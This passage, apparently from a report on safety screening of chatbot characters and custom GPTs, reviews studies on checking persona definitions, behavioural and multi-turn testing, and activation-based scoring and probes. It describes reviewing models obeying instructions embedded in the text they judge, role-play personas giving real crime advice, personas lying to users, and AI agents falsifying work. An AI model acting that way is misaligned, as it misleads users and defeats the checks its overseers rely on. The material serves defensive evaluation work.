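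A definition consists of instructions to a model, so a model reviewing it may follow those instructions instead of judging them. OpenAI tested its safeguard models with user messages that tried to make them break a higher-ranking instruction. The larger model resisted in 73 percent of cases and the smaller one in 51 percent. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates could differ when they classify text. A platform should still mark clearly where the definition begins and ends, and test whether instructions inside it can change the verdict.

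Finally, a definition may be harmless until the software combines it with other text. One field might describe a sports coach who accepts no excuses, and a background note that appears only when the user mentions feeling unwell might add that illness is an excuse. Neither line is alarming alone, but together they instruct the coach to ignore a warning sign.

### Reviewing the parts or the assembled prompt

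A platform can check each field when the creator saves it, or it can build the prompt that the persona's model will receive and check that. The two approaches produce different errors.

| | Parts checked separately | Assembled prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at finding | A violation stated in one field | A meaning that depends on several fields |
| Likely to miss | Harmless-looking parts that combine badly | A short passage in a very long prompt |
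| Likely false alarms | A villain's traits without the story that explains them | Notes that would never appear together |
| After an edit | Only the changed part needs checking | The whole prompt needs checking again |

Checking each field separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of six harmless fields has a 2 percent chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent.

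The assembled prompt shows more accurately what the persona's model receives, but it may have many versions. A definition with *n* background notes that can each be present or absent has 2*ⁿ* possible combinations, so ten notes allow 1,024 prompts and 20 allow more than a million. The prompt also varies with the conversation and the user's description of their own role, and a platform cannot know either in advance.

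One compromise is to check the basic definition alone, then with each note added separately, and finally with all the notes together. With ten notes, this takes only 12 checks. The last check includes any dangerous combination of notes. However, Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which models became less accurate when relevant information changed position and as inputs grew longer, even well below the maximum length, so the reviewing model may still miss the combination.

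Labeling each passage of the assembled prompt with its field could help the reviewing model name the fields that conflict or combine, so that a person can check just those. The reviewing model should also receive the picture, tags and public biography, even on services that never send them to the persona's model. None of the studies above compared these approaches, so whether the gain justifies the extra resources is an open question.

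### A sample clause for coaching characters

A policy for strict coaches has to allow sports training and forbid encouragement of eating disorders. The following clause is an invented example:

> A coaching character sets goals for a user's diet, weight or training and checks their progress.
>
> 1. The character must not set or approve a goal that would endanger the user's health.
> 2. The definition must tell the character to stop coaching and suggest medical help if the user reports signs of illness.
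> 3. Nobody may publish or promote a coaching character to help people maintain an eating disorder.
> 4. A strict manner, daily records and target weights do not break this policy by themselves.
> 5. If the evidence does not settle a point, answer "cannot tell" and name the missing evidence.

The fourth point states an exception that a human reviewer might take for granted. The fifth matters because a model that can answer only yes or no has to guess when the text doesn't address the question. A platform would also have to define "dangerous", preferably with medical advice, and test several wordings of the clause on labelled definitions to see whether the verdicts change.

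The two nutrition coaches have the same definition, so the clause gives the same result for each:

| Point | What the definition contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Dangerous goals | A target weight, but no figure | Cannot tell |
| 2. Response to illness | Nothing | Requirement not met |
| 3. Purpose | Nothing | Cannot tell |
| 4. Strict manner | A curt coach who checks records | No violation |

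A reviewer cannot settle the first point from the text because the danger depends on the user. A target that is safe for a healthy rower could be dangerous for someone who is already underweight. The danger also depends on whether the underlying model would accept a dangerous target, which the reviewer can find out only by talking to the persona.

The second point is the only requirement the text fails outright. The platform can ask both owners to add the missing instruction, which might protect some users whatever the owners intended. But an owner with bad intentions can add the instruction and lose nothing if the persona doesn't follow it.

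The definition contains no evidence on the third point, and more runs or longer reasoning can't supply any. The platform has to look at the accounts and their audiences.

A platform could drop the third point and judge only what a definition contains. This would treat identical texts the same way and make the rule easier to automate, but the platform would have to either allow both coaches or ban both, including the one for rowers.

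If the platform keeps the third point, it should record what evidence decided each case. Suppose it removes the harmful coach because of where the owner shared the link, and later uses past decisions as precedents. If it recorded only "removed", the reviewing model may recommend removing the rowers' coach too, even though that coach's owner didn't share a link in such a place.

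## Testing how a character behaves in conversation

The strict coach's definition does not show whether the persona would accept a dangerous target weight, but a tester can find out by talking to it. Behavioural testing doesn't require access to the definition, so it also works on custom GPTs with hidden instructions and on characters whose harmful part is in a settings file. Its main weaknesses are that a test covers only a few of the conversations a persona could have, and that an unsafe answer may come from the underlying model rather than the definition.

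### From a written rule to a verdict

A tester turns a rule into questions and asks the persona those questions. A judge, usually another language model, then checks which answers break the rule. Finally, the tester asks the model the same questions without the character definition. Rodriguez and colleagues automated this procedure for custom GPTs.

The researchers first expanded each rule into a list of permitted and prohibited acts, because a judge that works from a single sentence may decide similar cases differently. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty, for example, was one sentence long. The expanded version allowed a GPT to explain a concept or suggest improvements to a draft, but not to write a whole assignment.

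GPT-4o then read each GPT's title and description and wrote ten tailored questions. Five were direct requests for something the rule prohibits, and five put the request inside a story or role-play. Tailored questions are more relevant than general ones, but if the description hides the GPT's real purpose, the questions will be about the stated purpose instead. A platform can avoid this by basing some questions on the full definition.

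OpenAI has no programming interface for custom GPTs, so the researchers' software typed the questions into the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It received each question and answer with the expanded rule and returned a verdict and a short reason.

Three of the researchers labelled the same 30 answers to see whether people could agree on the verdicts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.83 for direct questions but only 0.13 for questions with a story or role-play, so the researchers left the story and role-play questions out of the main study. Such low agreement is a serious problem for testing characters, because almost everything a character says is part of a fiction.

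The judge's F1 score of 0.975 therefore applies only to direct questions. It is also based on just 40 answers, all labelled by one person. The judge got 39 of them right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy of 87 to almost 100 percent.

### One bad answer out of five

Rodriguez and colleagues count a GPT *G* as complying with a rule *P* only if every answer complies:

*C*(*G*, *P*) = *c*(*G*, *P*, *q*₁) × *c*(*G*, *P*, *q*₂) × … × *c*(*G*, *P*, *q*ₙ)

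Here *c* is 1 if the answer to a question complies and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation makes the product 0. This is reasonable for testing whether a GPT can produce prohibited content at all. But an extra question can only turn a pass into a fail, so a longer test will fail more chatbots even if their behaviour is the same. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of questions.

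The researchers searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and tested 782 GPTs with five direct questions each. Of these, 459 (58.7 percent) gave at least one answer that broke the rules. The rate was 98.0 percent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 percent for cybersecurity ones. Because the search terms came from the rules, 58.7 percent is not an estimate for the whole store. Shen and colleagues had judged GPTs there by their public text and classed about one in 370 as misused.

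Small changes in a question could also reverse the verdict. One cybersecurity GPT gave technical guidance on a monitoring tool when the request mentioned network administration. It refused when the request stated that the people being monitored had not consented, and it helped again when the request didn't mention consent.

Writing the questions and judging the answers for the whole evaluation cost $10.06, or just over one cent per GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25.

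### The same questions without the customisation

The researchers then put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 tests, with these results for GPT-4:

| | GPT-4 violates | GPT-4 complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom GPT violates | 348 | 34 | 382 |
| Custom GPT complies | 14 | 292 | 306 |
| Total | 362 | 326 | 688 |

Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 (91 percent) failed on questions that GPT-4 also failed without any customisation. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the base model. For example, one popular GPT was advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked.

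The 34 GPTs that failed only with customisation are the most likely to have instructions that cause violations. Another 14 failed only without it, so customisation raised the overall failure rate by only about three percentage points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and repeating each test several times would show how many.

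The comparison may also understate the effect of customisation, because a custom GPT that violates the rule in all five answers gets the same label as a base model that violates it in one. The researchers noticed that several romantic GPTs consistently adopted a romantic persona or linked to outside services, which the base models did not do. Comparing the share of violating answers would have captured more of this difference than comparing passes and fails.

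If a character behaves the same way as the base model, its author may still have harmful intent. For example, if the model already does homework on request, someone can offer a chatbot for cheating without writing any harmful instructions, just by giving it a suitable name and posting a link in the right forum.

### Do the tested rules still apply?

OpenAI banned GPTs that foster romantic companionship in January 2024, as Bai (2024) reported in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with a single set. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026. It still prohibits academic dishonesty and attempts to compromise other people's privacy but does not mention romantic companionship. OpenAI's *Service terms* require anyone who builds a GPT to follow these policies.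 Unless OpenAI has kept the ban in another document, the 98.0 percent figure describes violations of a rule that no longer applies.

A tester who saves the answers can judge them again whenever a rule changes. In this study, judging accounted for only $6.07 of the cost. Testers may also need new questions for new rules, though. The current policies prohibit promoting disordered eating, the rule most relevant to the nutrition coach, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not test for it.

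The policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so outside researchers who repeat the study could lose their accounts. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their automated use of the website already broke OpenAI's terms. A platform that tests its own characters doesn't have this problem.

### Five thousand questions on 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues tested characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. They used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public collection that covers 16 kinds of harm, in versions that its makers had reworked to be more challenging. On each platform, they selected 100 popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing. Each character answered 50 questions, so each platform received the full set twice.

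The researchers asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They asked it twice in a row because some characters always start with a fixed reply and some platforms cut long answers short. A model called MD-Judge then rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. On 500 answers the researchers had labelled, its F1 score was 0.868.

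On average, 65.1 percent of the platforms' answers were unsafe, with rates ranging from just under 39 percent on LoveScape to 80 percent on Joyland. Ten ordinary language models averaged 17.7 percent, and none reached 25 percent.

This gap combines the effects of the character definitions, the models and the platforms' filters, so it does not measure the effect of the definitions alone. Many platforms run models they have adapted for role-play with fewer restrictions, and the ordinary models in the comparison were different ones. Wei and colleagues also had no control like Rodriguez and colleagues', in which a similar model answers without the customisation.

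Comparing characters on the same platform gives better evidence that definitions matter. If all of a platform's characters were equally unsafe, their scores would differ only by chance, following a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated sets of 50 coin tosses. The scores departed from this pattern on all 16 platforms. When the researchers divided an ordinary model's answers among 100 imaginary characters, the scores did follow a binomial distribution.

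### Which traits went with unsafe answers

To find out which characters were less safe, Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each one's traits from its name, tags, description and opening scene. They then subtracted the platform's average from each character's share of unsafe answers. The table shows some of the resulting averages.

| Trait | Difference from the platform's average, in percentage points |
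| --- | --- |
| Villain or member of a criminal group | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| Enemy of the user | +8 |
| Dislikes the user | +5 |
| Likes the user | −2 |
| Friend of the user | −4 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

A character's personality and relationship with the user were among the features most strongly linked to safety. The character's race and the setting of the story hardly mattered. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

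Wei and colleagues were more concerned that villains gave advice on real crimes than that they were rude, which users may expect. The advice suggests that a role can weaken safeguards outside the story. The study shows only a correlation, because cruel characters may also differ from humble ones in other ways. An experiment could settle this by changing one trait in a definition and asking the same questions again.

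These averages also reveal little about any one character. If a character's true rate of unsafe answers is 65 percent, a 50-question test will usually give a result between 52 and 78 percent, a range wide enough to obscure a 13-point difference between a cruel character and an average one.

### Predicting safety from traits

Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify less safe characters without talking to them. The classifiers used the labelled traits, the character's popularity and whether the platform allowed it to produce adult content. Of the six methods tested, gradient boosting performed best, with an F1 score of 0.81. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

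That score comes from an easier task than a platform would face. The researchers called a character "unsafer" if its share of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They left out the characters in between because they considered either label acceptable. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would exclude about 34 percent of characters, including many of the hardest to classify. A platform would have to decide how to handle those characters too.

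The results for individual kinds of harm were weaker. The best F1 score ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats, and it was below 0.67 for nine of the 16 categories. On a test set with equal numbers of safer and less safe characters, flagging every character would give an F1 of 0.67. The labels are probably part of the problem. With 50 questions spread over 16 categories, each character answered only about three per category, so one answer could change its label.

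Some of the useful predictors were demographic, such as being a young adult or overweight. To explain the link between appearance and safety, Wei and colleagues suggest that the model may associate a large body with threat, or that character authors may tend to give certain bodies to certain personalities. Either way, a platform should not review a character more strictly because its author described it as overweight. This would be unfair to harmless authors, and harmful ones could avoid it by deleting the word.

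A high score also doesn't show what the author wanted, since a horror villain is supposed to be menacing. The classifier uses only public information, so it could miss an author with bad aims who writes a friendly public description. In the slides for their talk, Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve the predictions by using the full definitions, which the researchers could not see.

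Comparing the prediction with the results of a behavioural test might be more useful for finding disguised characters. Unsafe answers are expected from a villain, but if a humble, friendly character gives just as many, a reviewer has good reason to read its definition. Wei and colleagues did not try this, though their data would allow it.

### How many questions a test needs

A persona may break a rule only occasionally. If it does so in a share *p* of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance that a test with *n* questions finds no violation is

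(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of a character's replies are violations, a 20-question test will show no violations about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A tester needs 59 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, or 299 if the rate is 1 percent.

Five questions are very few by this standard. A GPT that passes all five could still have a true violation rate as high as 45 percent on such questions, at the 95 percent confidence level. The 323 GPTs that passed Rodriguez and colleagues' test may therefore include many that sometimes break the rules, and the researchers regard the failure rate they measured as a lower bound.

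Longer tests create the opposite problem when a single bad answer is enough to fail. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2.5 percent of compliant answers as violations:

| Questions | Chance of missing a 5% violation rate | Chance that a fully compliant persona fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 12% |
| 20 | 36% | 40% |
| 59 | 5% | 78% |

With 59 questions, the test would catch nearly every persona with a 5 percent violation rate, but it would also fail most personas that never break the rule. Having a person read the answers that the judge flags would solve this. A fully compliant persona would have one or two flagged answers on average, so checking them would take far less time than reading all 59.

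The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but 20 versions of the same question may succeed or fail together. A test needs to repeat some questions to show how much the answers vary by chance, and to ask about different situations to show where the persona fails.

Testers need fewer questions if they choose them well. Suppose a coach breaks the rule in half of its answers to users who feel ill, but never otherwise. If a tenth of the questions mention illness, the overall violation rate is 5 percent, and a tester who asks 20 random questions will miss the problem 36 percent of the time. With five questions that all mention illness, that falls to 3 percent. If the harmful instruction is in a background note, questions that don't trigger the note will never reveal it. A platform can read the notes and write a question to trigger each one, but an outside tester usually can't.

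Outsiders also face limits on how many questions they can ask. The ChatGPT website allowed Rodriguez and colleagues 50 messages every three hours per account. At that rate, one account would need almost ten days to ask each of the 782 GPTs five questions, and nearly four months to ask each of them 59.

### Harm that appears late in a conversation

Some personas behave well at first and break a rule only after several exchanges. Wei and colleagues' test could not detect this because it started a new chat for every question. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that their direct questions may miss violations that emerge in longer conversations.

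In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to measure how the length of a conversation affects its likelihood of becoming unsafe. They created 1,300 combinations of a user, a companion character and a situation. One language model played the user, with instructions to press the character towards a particular kind of harm. Ten models, including the one that played the user, took turns playing the character, and their instructions did not reveal what the test was about. Of the conversations with a single exchange, 9.8 percent became unsafe. The share rose to 19.7 percent with three exchanges, 25.1 percent with five and 28.1 percent with seven.

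Of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations, only 16 percent became unsafe at the character's first reply, while 44 percent did so after the third. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of them.

A longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong, so this does not prove that later replies are riskier in themselves. If each reply independently had a 9.8 percent chance of being unsafe, about 51 percent of seven-exchange conversations would contain an unsafe one, but only 28.1 percent did. The simulated users also seem to have applied pressure more slowly when they had more time. In the longest conversations, fewer than 5 percent of first replies were unsafe.

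*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the conversation history matters. Nearly all of the models' first replies were safe, but only about 45 percent of their eleventh replies were. The simulated users' messages became safer as the conversations went on, but the models' replies did not recover, evidently because the earlier messages still influenced them. A tester who takes a question from late in a conversation and asks it in a new chat may therefore get a much safer answer.

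The judge should score every reply, because a test that scored only the last one would miss the problem in conversations that recovered. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports four patterns in 810 simulated conversations: some stayed at low risk throughout, some got worse gradually, some got worse early and stayed that way, and some recovered after a bad stretch.

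### What the simulated user does

The result also depends on how the user reacts. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, using several variants of each situation. When the teenager objected to an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication or drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had a system prompt about teenage users. A test should therefore continue the same opening in several ways, including one where the user objects.

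The choice of model to play the user also makes a large difference. Liao, Li and colleagues ran the same 130 situations with four models in that role. When GPT-4o mini played the user, 5.1 percent of conversations were unsafe, compared with 18.7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used Gemini for the main study because it provoked the most failures. That is sensible when looking for weaknesses, but its rates do not show how often real users would see unsafe replies. Figures for two platforms are comparable only if the same model played the user in both tests.

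*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) instead uses real conversations, including 229 chats of two to five exchanges in which the first violation came after a clean opening. Real users' messages are more natural than simulated ones, but the users were replying to another chatbot, so their messages may not fit what the persona under test has just said.

Simulated users can also represent people whom researchers could not ethically expose to a harmful chatbot. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine such users, including some with eating disorders, and had them talk to Replika, a companion app. This approach would suit the nutrition coach if clinicians check whether the simulated users behave realistically.

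### A friend no safer than a bully

A long conversation gives the definition more time to take effect but also gives the underlying model more chances to fail. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bully) that ran on the same default model. Each character had 120 conversations of 20 exchanges with simulated users in a suicidal crisis.

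The researchers measured the share of conversations that contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. It was 85.0 percent for the friend, 86.7 percent for the bully and 92.5 percent for the therapist. Among general-purpose chatbots in the same test, it was 16.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

So the friendly definitions offered no visible protection, and most of the harm probably came from the model and the rest of the platform, which all three characters shared. This does not contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that friendly characters are somewhat safer on average. Three characters are too few to test that finding, and when nearly every conversation fails, differences between characters are hard to detect. The figures also depend on an automated judge. Six experts reviewed its definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check its verdicts.

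A reviewer who tested only the bully character might have blamed its definition for the result. Testing the friend character too shows that removing the bully would have solved very little.

### A test plan for the coach

For the nutrition coach, the most informative comparison would run the same model with the original definition, with a similar but patient coach, and with no definition. The patient coach is needed because any coaching role, whatever the coach's tone, might make the model more willing to set targets.

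The questions should be based on the coach's rule. Some simulated users would ask for a target that is unsafe for them, some would report signs of illness, and others would have ordinary training goals. After the same opening, one user would accept the coach's advice, another would object, and a third would mention feeling unwell only after several exchanges. Clinicians should help decide which replies count as dangerous.

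Suppose the strict coach breaks the rule in 15 of 100 conversations and the patient one in 5 of 100. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points, so the strict wording probably contributes to the harm. With only 20 conversations each, the same rates would mean three failures and one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The comparison also shows what might fix the problem. If only the strict coach fails often, its author can reword its definition. If both coaches fail often but the plain model doesn't, the platform could add a standard safeguard to every coaching character. If all three fail equally often, the platform has to change the model or filter its replies, because removing this coach would leave the others just as dangerous.

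## Measuring a persona's effect inside the model

Testing the nutrition coach takes dozens of conversations, and someone has to judge the replies. For some traits, researchers can also calculate a score from the numbers a model computes while it reads the definition, before the persona writes anything. The score measures how strongly the definition pushes the model towards a trait such as toxicity, but not whether the character does any harm.

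### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of steps called layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of a system prompt reflect much of the text before it.

Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find the direction for one trait, researchers collect replies that show it and replies that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use this formula, here in words:

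*v* = average of *h*(*x*) over replies with the trait − average of *h*(*x*) over replies without it

Here *h*(*x*) is the average activation over the tokens of reply *x* at one layer. The subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as grammar and the subject of the questions.

A new prompt with activations *a* then gets a score by projection, which measures how far *a* extends in the direction of *v*:

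*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The dot product *a* · *v* multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Replies from harsh characters average (4, 3) and replies from gentle ones average (1, −1). Subtracting gives a harshness direction of (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Three new definitions might score as follows:

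| Definition | Activations at the last token | Calculation | Harshness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict coach | (3, 2) | (3 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 | 3.4 |
| Patient coach | (1, 0) | (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 | 0.6 |
| Pirate | (5, −3) | (5 × 3 − 3 × 4) / 5 | 0.6 |

On this scale the harsh replies average 4.8 and the gentle ones −0.2, so the strict coach is much closer to the harsh group. The pirate gets the same score as the patient coach even though its point is much further out, because most of that distance is at right angles to the harshness direction. Each score measures only one trait, so a platform would need a separate direction for each kind of harm in its policy. Even then, the rowers' coach and its twin would get identical scores.

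### Scoring a system prompt before the first reply

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their software needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lists harmful intent, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts among the traits Chen and colleagues studied. They used the directions to monitor a model in use and to predict how further training would change it. They also steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it wrote, which changed how strongly the trait appeared in its replies.

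Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the method to the system prompts of companion chatbots. They built directions for eight traits in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 situations, which produced 400 replies. A judge rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't match their prompt. They then scored new system prompts from the activations at the last token.

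To check the scores, they had a language model write 25 prompts per trait, each requesting the trait at a level from 1 to 5. The *R*² values below are the share of the variation in scores that the requested level explained.

| Trait | *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| Empathy, sociability, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Inventing facts | 0.34 |

These figures are less impressive than they look because they compare the score with what the prompt requested, not with what the chatbot said. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best results on these same prompts. The prompts were written to express the trait, which a disguised definition is meant to hide.

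The scores also depend on a prompt's length and style. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same, and that scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Character definitions range from a subtitle to thousands of words, and many are lists of fragments, so a platform would have to compare each definition with others of similar length and style.

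The most worrying traits may be the hardest to build a direction for. When Zeng and colleagues tried to find an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write any examples, so they had nothing to average. They had to take the direction from a differently trained version of the model.

### A map of 275 roles

A platform can measure how far a definition moves the model from its ordinary behaviour, even though it can't build a direction for every character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure in *The Assistant Axis* for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

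The study used 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and pirate, each with five system prompts written with the help of a language model. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, producing 1,200 replies per role. A judge separated replies that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. Averaging the model's activations across a role's replies gave that role a position in activation space.

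Next, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The default assistant, the model with no role to play, was very close to the consultants' end. It was somewhere in the middle on the directions along which the roles differed next most.

The Assistant Axis comes from a simpler subtraction, the average activations of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. A low position on it means the model is behaving differently from usual. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the same axis, notes that the axis measures movement away from the default persona but does not show which persona has replaced it.

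A character's position also changes during a conversation. With no system prompt, the models stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code, but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77). A score based on the definition alone therefore leaves out much of what determines a persona's later behaviour.

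To monitor a persona in conversation, a platform should read the activations while the model writes its replies rather than while it processes the user's words. In a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the model's position while processing the user's words was almost the same whichever persona was answering.

### Limiting the drift

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, the software applies

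*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

where *h* is the current activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum. If *τ* is 3 and the position is 5, nothing changes. If the position is 2, the software adds 1 × *v*, which brings it up to 3.

The researchers tested this with 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a system prompt that cast the model as someone likely to fulfil it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89 percent of these combinations, but to less than 5 percent of the requests alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama. It did not lower their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

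A 60 percent cut from those starting rates is substantial, but it would still leave roughly 26 to 35 percent of the answers harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these tests, so the results could be somewhat worse on new ones.

None of the four ability tests measured how well a model plays a character, which is what users of a character platform want from it. In one example, Qwen still accepted the role of a dealer in inside information but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is encouraging, but a limit that pulls every persona towards a consultant might also make harmless characters, such as a pirate, dull.

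### Does the axis hold up?

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the English axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original, so the direction doesn't depend on the exact list of roles.

The measurement depends on the language. The researchers repeated the procedure in 30 other languages, and similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30, the default assistant, with no assigned role, fell below the minimum calibrated on English. A platform that flagged any chatbot below that minimum would therefore flag ordinary assistants in these languages.

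*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from the assistant to role-play personas, but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. That seems sensible for screening too.

### Pirates, demons and angels

A persona's distance from the default assistant is a poor measure of harm. In Qwen, the roles least similar to the default assistant include harmless ones such as the pirate, the poet and the comedian. Nearly every character on a role-play platform is meant to be something other than an assistant, so a detector based on distance would flag much of the catalogue, including most villains in novels.

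Lu and colleagues measured how well a model's distance from the assistant persona predicted harmful answers. They gave the model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position as it answered, and then made a harmful request. Across 2,750 such openings, each paired with 440 requests, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

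Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end of the axis. This is good evidence about openly harmful requests, but the test did not cover personas that politely mislead their users. A fake financial adviser would speak much like the consultants at that end, and a persona can fall there even if its advice is dishonest.

Traits that sound safe can also be misleading. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a conscientious and agreeable personality, either with a system prompt or by steering its activations along the directions for those two traits. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.8 percent of harmful requests with the system prompt and 81.8 percent with steering, although the personality was about equally noticeable in harmless conversations. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed partly away from the one associated with refusing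 requests.

People who write character definitions can't normally steer activations, so this form of attack is unlikely. But the result shows that a high score on a direction labelled "conscientious" need not mean that the model will refuse harmful requests. The problem depends on the model, as Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen models gave far fewer unsafe answers under steering. The ranking of prompted personas from safest to most dangerous was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between models, so their behaviour in one model is a fairly good guide to which will be riskiest in another.

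### Can a probe catch a persona that lies?

Distance can't identify a polite liar, so a platform might try to detect false statements with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default.

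Most of the probes seemed to work in the first test, where every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed a plain assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed just by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, one probe's AUC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, where 0.5 is chance.

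Many of the probes had evidently learned to detect instruction-following rather than truth. In another test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, and almost all the probes ranked the false answers as more truthful. On a character platform, a persona that lies when its definition includes an instruction to lie is following instructions, so such a probe could rate it as honest.

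The researchers trained a better probe on examples in which obeying an instruction meant giving a wrong answer. Its AUC was 0.98 in both persona tests on Llama. Fictional personas were still the hardest for it. The questions also all had yes-or-no answers, while misleading advice about diet or money is rarely that clear-cut.

### What internal scores add to screening

Internal readings can reveal a change that behavioural tests miss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, internal trait readings and behaviour changed together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal readings rose steadily, while the answers stayed much the same until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same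 model's answers shifted too. Kaplan changed the models by training and not with system prompts, but platforms should still test personas with reasoning both on and off.

Probes also need little computation, about a millionth of what a separate monitoring model uses according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), because they reuse calculations that the model being monitored already makes. That study also improved detection of malicious requests by adding a short classification question after the user's text and reading the activations at the end of the question. A platform could do the same after a character definition, though the study did not test this.

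Low cost doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. A probe for falsified work by AI agents in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979, which sounds nearly perfect. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the cases, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. Suppose a detector with these rates screened 37,000 definitions, of which 100 were harmful, about the share of misused GPTs found on the GPT Store:

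| False positive rate | Harmful definitions flagged | Harmless definitions flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 57 | 738 | 7% |
| 1% | 19 | 369 | 5% |

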